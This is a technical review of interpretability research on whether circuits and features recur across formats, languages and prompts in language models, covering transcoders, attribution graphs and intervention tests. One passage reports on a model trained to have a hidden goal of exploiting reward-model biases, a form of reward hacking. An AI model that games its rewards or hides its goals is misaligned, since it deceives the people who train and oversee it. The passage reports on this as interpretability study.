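To check that this result did not depend on the estimated scores, the researchers patched the digit circuit's activations from the original problem into the altered one. The more this restored the preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random neurons from the same layers.

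Measures simpler than circuit loading also predict success. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token accounted for 11.9% of the variance in success in English, 20.4% in Spanish and 11.1% in Italian, while circuit loading accounted for 11.0%, 5.3% and 6.0%. Loading still added information beyond uncertainty in all three languages, and it predicted success at least as well as classifiers trained on the model's activations.

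de Varda and colleagues caution that their circuits are only sets of neurons, and that sharing neurons does not show that two formats share an algorithm. They also report no overlap with an unrelated task, so some of the shared neurons could be generic. Equally, a low overlap does not show that the algorithms differ. In Kisako and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in words performed sums in numerals as well as the numeral circuit did.

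### Arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbolic sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. They looked for important neurons using only problems the model had solved, which avoids the difficulty with the Italian circuits. The answer was a single number token in every format, so the neurons that produce it had the same function each time.

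In Llama-3-8B, the three formats overlapped most in the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap fell as the lists grew longer. This suggests a shared core, since generic overlap alone would tend to increase as the lists grew. Removing the shared neurons impaired arithmetic in all three formats, while removing random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer preserved nearly all the performance. But this test left every attention head and all the early layers intact, so it examines only the last stage of the calculation.

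Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful prompt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from a shared circuit being in the wrong state rather than from the model using a different one.

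A simpler explanation for the corrections is that copying the neurons may have transferred the finished answer. The copied neurons came from layer 16 and above, and from layer 19 onwards a linear classifier could read the answer from the residual stream more than half the time. Such a transfer would show that the formats represent answers compatibly, but not that the failed prompt was using the same circuit to calculate. Copying only neurons from layers before the answer is readable would be a better test.

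Earlier work had found that individual neurons in these models respond to simple patterns, such as results within a certain range or with a certain remainder. To examine what the shared neurons do, Naganna and colleagues classified each one by its patterns, separately in each format. For addition, 53.9% of the neurons had exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, compared with 20 to 25% for the other operations and an average of 30.6% across all operations. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between the types found in any two formats. Most neurons therefore seem to keep part of their function when the format changes, which a list of shared neurons could not have shown.

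### The same task in English and Chinese

A translated prompt can pose the same task in almost entirely different words. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the Mary task to BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, in English and Chinese. How often each head contributed strongly had a correlation of 0.72 between the two languages. As a control, they compared the English Mary task with an English past-tense task, and the correlation was 0.48. Much of the similarity between languages would therefore appear between unrelated tasks too, and they suspect that some of the heads are generic. They also found that most of the important heads had the same functions in both languages, which is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the correlation.

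GPT-2 small and a separately trained Chinese model with the same architecture also had similar circuits, with duplicate-token, induction, inhibition and name-mover heads. This similarity suggests that training tends to produce this procedure, which makes it less likely that Wang and colleagues' account describes a peculiarity of one network. It cannot be reuse, because the two models share no weights.

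The past-tense task tested whether a mechanism disappears in a language where it is not needed. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the verb has to change to "walked" in English but stays the same in Chinese. In the small model Qwen2-0.5B, the heads that copied the verb were important in both languages. Removing the last few MLP blocks cut how often the model ranked the English past tense above the present from 97% to 47%. The correct verb was the top prediction 58% of the time in English before the removal and 18% after, while in Chinese the rate only fell from 25% to 24%. The low starting rate in Chinese weakens the comparison. Still, correctly predicting both where a component will recur and where it will not is stronger evidence for an explanation than predicting recurrence alone.

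Franco and colleagues added Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the Mary task in another multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits for different languages used mostly the same heads, but the signals between those heads often depended on the language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so swapping the two names changed a circuit more than translating the whole prompt did. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though this is based on only six language pairs. Heads are a coarse unit for such comparisons, and researchers have also looked for individual features that languages share.

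### Fixing the heads before changing the format

Most of these studies search for a circuit in each format and then compare the results. A researcher can also choose components in one format and test the same ones in another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* did this in Pythia-410M. It selected eight heads by measuring, on long strings of two symbols, how the number of each symbol affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no".

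In the ordinary-language test, the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to judge whether more of them supported one state than the other. The reports used the two state words equally often, so the model could not succeed by counting words. It was right 77.2% of the time. The table shows the results after the researchers removed eight heads.

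| How the heads were chosen | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| On symbols only | 8.2 |
| On ordinary-language reports | 15.2 |
| At random, from the same layers | 0.8 |

The heads chosen using symbols had about half the effect of those chosen using reports, and ten times the effect of random heads. This is good evidence of partial reuse, because the researchers could not adjust the selection to suit the second format. The same procedure lowered accuracy by 8.6 points in Pythia-1B and 4.9 points in GPT-2.

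As the study acknowledges, the heads might not weigh evidence in either format. Both formats require "yes" or "no", so the heads might only help to produce those words. Another experiment, which used symbols, gives some reason to suspect this. Heads chosen with the answer words "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the effect of the symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". In a wider scan, a fixed set of heads met the study's standard for strong reuse in only 6% of 1,024 combinations of symbol order and answer words. Repeating the test on reports with answers other than "yes" and "no" would help show whether the heads weigh the evidence or only help to produce the answer.

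## Features that recur across attribution graphs

Researchers can also work out what a single feature represents on one prompt and then look for the same feature on others. A feature's label can be much more precise than an attention head's. The most detailed cases come from two papers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for drawing attribution graphs, which show how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

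### Building an attribution graph

An MLP block is hard to interpret because many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a dictionary that imitates the block. It takes the block's input h, computes a long list of feature activations z, most of which are zero, and predicts the block's output m from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

m ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ sets small values to zero, and the transcoder learns the W and b terms. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small.

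Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) explain in *CLT-Forge* that similar features often appear in several layers, so a graph built from ordinary transcoders can have many nodes for one concept.

The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing the MLP blocks with a transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on about half of the test prompts.

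To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing part of each block's output back in as "error nodes", which have no interpretation. They also hold attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

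A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) measures how strongly its output reaches the input of t.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They rescale the sizes of the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1, then sum the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

This gives each node's total influence on the output. Keeping only the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence typically removes nine-tenths of all nodes. The researchers label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group features with related roles into supernodes by hand. In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a "Dallas" supernode activates a "Texas" one, which helps activate "say Austin". *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process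 images, and also uses human experts to derive the final circuit.

Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph shows what information heads moved but not why they attended where they did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but leaves out the induction step that found it. It would also miss how the inhibition heads direct the name movers in the Mary circuit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, but Draye and colleagues still list fixed attention as a limitation of their software.

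A graph describes the rebuilt model, so the researchers check it by suppressing or adding features in the original model. They hold the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values calculated in advance. This forces direct effects up to that layer to match the graph, so the informative results are the indirect effects and the changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the layer that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features beyond their normal range.

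Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a label to suit the result. But their cases are not a random sample, because they published successes. They estimate that they got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### An addition feature in text without a sum

On the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the sum and computes its last digit along separate paths. One feature on the last-digit path is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5.

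The label of this 6+9 feature is unusually reliable because the researchers measured the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Labels based on ordinary text were less reliable. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a 6+9 feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it in the text.

Lindsey and colleagues then found the feature active in text that contains no written sum. The first example was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 to 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. The second was a table of business costs, where adding 8,970 to 26,880 gives a number that begins with 35. The third was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to the year before, 1959, gives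 the correct year of publication, 1995.

Of the citation and the two tables, the researchers traced and tested only the citation. Its graph contained five features also found in simple sums, and features for the journal's founding year. When they replaced the 6+9 feature with a 9+9 feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9+9. If the intervention had merely disrupted the last digit, an 8 would have appeared about one time in nine. This is good evidence that the feature helps with addition in citations too. Its role in the two tables is inferred from where it was active.

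The results were not as clear for every digit. In the original sum, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 changed the answer to 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2.

Some of the examples could also be coincidences, because Lindsey and colleagues started from text where the feature was active and then looked for a reason to expect a 5. A table full of numbers contains many possible pairs, and they say only that there was "often" such a reason. A stricter test would use the label to predict, from the journal and volume, which of thousands of citations should activate the feature, and then count the false positives and false negatives.

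The model expected a 5 in all three examples, so they also fit the earlier, mistaken label. They support the claim that the feature takes part in addition outside written sums, but only the grid of 10,000 sums showed which addition it performs.

Later features can use the result of an addition in different ways. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate step towards 27. Labelling the 4 + 5 features "say 9" would describe only the first effect.

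### Features shared between languages and poems

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the supernodes they regarded as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs. A feature that is active on several prompts can therefore have little influence on some of the answers.

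The interventions are more convincing than these counts. The researchers replaced the antonym features on each of the three prompts with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in that prompt's language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The substituted features all came from English prompts, but they also worked in circuits that produced French or Chinese words.

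However, the synonym features had to be raised to an unnatural strength, about four times their usual activation, before they changed the answer, and the main experiment used six times. An important connection from the antonym features to the features for "large" also seems to run through attention, so the graphs do not show how the model finds the opposite.

The researchers compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations to see whether sharing extends beyond such prompts. They measured the overlap (Jaccard index) between the features active anywhere in each version, with unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as a baseline. Features in the middle layers were much less tied to one language than those at the beginning and end of the model.

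The researchers also tested features for planned words on new poems. When the model had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the next line. When they added the "rabbit" feature, or a "green" feature from another poem, in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that feature's word in 70% of cases.

In the original poem, changing the planning features affected the final word only when the researchers changed them at the line break. This supports the more specific claim that the features represent a plan, because a strong "rabbit" feature might otherwise make the model write "rabbit" wherever someone adds it. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they investigated, so the model may not always plan, or the dictionary may lack features for some planned words.

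### Features that are active almost everywhere

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model's training data included fictional documents about these biases. In ordinary text, one of its features was active almost exclusively in passages that discussed these biases.

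The same feature was active in each of 100 short dialogues between a user and an assistant. When the researchers kept the questions but removed the dialogue format, it was active in only one. It also appeared with related features in graphs for several odd habits, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem. Suppressing these features lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

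The contrast between the two formats is informative because it connects the biases to the model's role as an assistant. But finding the feature in another dialogue's graph is as uninformative as finding a generic component in another circuit, so the evidence has to come from the feature's effects.

The same problem arises with what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring" features. In arithmetic prompts, many features seem to represent only that the text is about numbers, and others only that the answer should be a number. These features recur, their labels are correct, and the model's output depends on them, but they do not explain how the model produces one number rather than another.

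### How the dictionary can distort recurrence

As with attention heads, recurrence can support a feature's label if the researcher fixed the label before seeing the new prompt. But the dictionary determines which features can recur, and a different dictionary may divide the same computation differently.

A dictionary can split one concept into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Features also seemed to become less general as dictionaries grew. Splitting is another reason why a feature's failure to recur across prompts is weak evidence that the prompts use different mechanisms.

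In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the role of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities might be active for every American city except New York and Los Angeles, because those have their own features. A researcher who tested the label "American city" on New York would wrongly conclude that the label was incorrect.

Supernodes partly solve these problems, since several narrow features can together represent one concept. But a recurring supernode may not contain the same features each time. In a graph about Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name, because the part of its meaning that concerned Jordan was relevant to the prompt. This can be reasonable when explaining one prompt, but if researchers can choose a different group for each prompt, they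 can find a recurring "Michael Jordan" supernode too easily. To test recurrence, they should apply the original group of features unchanged to the new prompt.

The number of recurring features also depends on the type of transcoder. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. If another prompt about Copenhagen used the same features, a simple count of recurring features would be higher with the per-layer transcoders, even though the model's computation was the same.

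Some features in attribution graphs closely match a single neuron in both input and output. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) counted these features in up to 200 graphs for each combination of model and transcoder, and found them rare in early layers and common in late ones. Researchers can check whether such a feature recurs by looking at the neuron itself, which makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of the dictionary. The feature's label could still be wrong, because one neuron can have several functions.

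### Labels from probe prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to replace hand labelling with fixed rules. They used Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder of about 2.5 million features. For each original prompt, a language model wrote four or five "probe" prompts with similar grammar but different content. The researchers then recorded where each feature was most active and summarised the results in a signature.

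Rules assign each feature one of four roles based on its signature. A feature can detect a single word, detect a broader concept, respond diffusely to a relationship, or promote a word the model is about to produce. For example, a feature counts as a single-word detector if it peaks on that word in at least 80% of the probes. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot graphs and froze them before the main experiment.

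Comparing several prompts helped Birardi and Paulo interpret a feature in layer 20, which they concluded promotes the word "capital". The feature was active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so on that prompt alone it looked like a detector of "is". But it was inactive on "is" in "A state in the United States is Texas", and its strongest activation was on "the" just before "capital city".

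The feature may have a somewhat broader function, promoting capitals in general, whether by name or by description, since it was also active on "is" just before "Austin" and on "as the" before "seat of government". The probes ruled out the label "is", but did not show which of these other labels was best.

The researchers tested their labels with 44,596 interventions. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, for example, they suppressed features labelled as Texas-related and amplified those labelled as California-related. They did this for every ordered pair of the 50 US states, and for smaller sets of books, products and paintings. They intervened on three groups of features, such as city, state and capital, separately and in every combination.

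The table shows how often the intended answer appeared. Every column includes a search for a better intervention strength after failures.

| Subject | Pairs | Labelled features, best combination for each pair | Labelled features, all three groups together | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
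| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The random sets had as many features in each layer as the labelled sets but came from outside the relevant supernodes. The most influential features had the same total influence in the graph as the labelled ones. Labels therefore helped select features that could change the answer to the intended one.

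The 72.8% figure exaggerates the labelled features' advantage because they had seven chances to succeed, one for each combination of groups, while the most influential features had only one. The fairer comparison for US states is 43.1% for the labelled features and 4.2% for the most influential ones, which is still a large difference. For paintings, the figures are 11.1% and 7.1%, and even the best combination was not significantly better than the influential features on the 56 pairs available for comparison.

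The random control results also contain an unexplained inconsistency. With the default strength and all groups together, Birardi and Paulo report success on 31.4% of state pairs for labelled features and 4.6% for random ones. But they report only 0.7% for the best of three random sets, which should succeed at least as often as a single set. Labelled features do much better than random ones by either figure.

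A smaller test gives more direct evidence for the labels. In a public graph of the Dallas prompt, a person had sorted 22 features into five supernodes. Using these groups, the researchers changed the answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states. With the automatic labels, they changed it for 40. When they shuffled the labels among the same 22 features, none of the swaps worked. This control keeps the set of features constant, but it covers only one target.

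The failures show that a label can relate to the right subject without specifying what the features will make the model output. When the researchers tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company that makes Windows to the founder of Oculus, amplifying the "company" features made the model output a product, the Rift. In another case, features grouped under Kansas made it output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

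Removing the original answer was much easier than producing the new one. For US states, random features removed it 83% of the time, compared with 93% for labelled features. On the other three subjects, random features removed it more often than labelled ones. A drop in behaviour after suppression, such as the fall in extra verses from 48% to 12%, is therefore weak evidence for a label unless random features have less effect. Changing 1995 to 1998 is stronger evidence because the label predicted a particular new answer.

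Random controls are also important because dictionaries can look interpretable even when the network has learned nothing. Birardi and Paulo cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025), which found that automatic interpretability scores and standard reconstruction measures can be similar for trained and untrained transformers. Even an untrained network gives different words different activations, so a dictionary could find a feature that responds to one word. The feature would recur wherever that word does, and its label would seem right each time, but the recurrence would reflect the input rather than a mechanism the network had learned.

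### Scaffold features in pairs of graphs

Birardi and Paulo also compared pairs of graphs within each subject. They call features "scaffold" if they appear in both graphs and belong to the same supernode in each. In the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 119 features were scaffold and carried about half of the total influence. Another 29 appeared in both graphs but in different supernodes, while 55 were only in the Dallas graph and 62 only in the Oakland graph. The two graphs therefore shared 148 of 265 features, a Jaccard index of about 56%. This pair was unusually similar, at around the 93rd percentile for US states.

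The next table gives averages for all pairs. The last three columns divide the shared features according to whether their supernodes matched.

| Subject | Jaccard index | Early layers | Late layers | Same supernode | Different but fitting | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% | 16.2% | 7.3% |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% | 12.8% | 39.7% |
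| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% | 9.9% | 19.1% |

Birardi and Paulo present the Jaccard indices as evidence that features are stable when the wording changes, but the indices seem to measure overlap between prompts about different states, books or products. The number of comparisons matches the number of pairs of subjects. For example, they report 1,225 comparisons for the 50 states, which make 1,225 pairs.

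Much of that overlap probably comes from the shared template. The Dallas and Oakland prompts share seven of their eight words, so features that respond to "capital" or "containing" should appear in both graphs whatever mechanism the model uses to find the answer. The fall in overlap from early to late layers fits this explanation. All the overlaps were well above chance, but a better baseline would be two prompts that share most of their words but ask different questions.

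Fifteen of the features that changed supernode were labeled "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. Birardi and Paulo count this as an appropriate reassignment, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe each graph. But the first label fails when tested on the Oakland graph, because a feature that promotes only Austin should not help the model say Sacramento. These features may promote state capitals in general, but a researcher would have to test that label on a third state.

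The high rate of inconsistent labels for books may be partly measurement error, because the researchers matched labels by keyword and suspect that this worked poorly for literary names. They also found that subjects with more influence in scaffold features tended to have more successful swaps at the default settings. This is very little evidence that scaffold features make a swap work, because there were only four subjects and one exception to the ordering.

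### Recurrence over hundreds of graphs

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of how AI agents store information, counted how often features recurred across 200 attribution graphs for each of two Qwen3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, graphs for prompts in the same category had an average Jaccard index of 0.276, compared with 0.153 for prompts in different categories. The difference was statistically clear, but graphs from different categories still overlapped more than half as much as graphs from the same category.

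In the model with 0.6 billion parameters, the features that recurred most often had no detectable causal role. Setting them to zero changed the probability of the answer by 0.008 on average, compared with 0.004 for random features, and the difference was not significant. A researcher who ranked features by recurrence alone would have selected these features as the core of the circuit.

Which features recur also depends on what the researcher traces. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, drew two graphs for each prompt. One traced the next token, as usual, and the other traced the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing those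 found only in the next-token graph changed the token on every prompt but left the score at 101.8.

The model can therefore use a feature to represent toxicity even if the feature is missing from the graph of its answer. The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the score. Palit and colleagues also found that the probe graphs for different prompts shared a core of features but differed at the periphery. A search limited to next-token graphs could miss some of this recurrence, because it would leave out features that represent a concept without affecting the next word.
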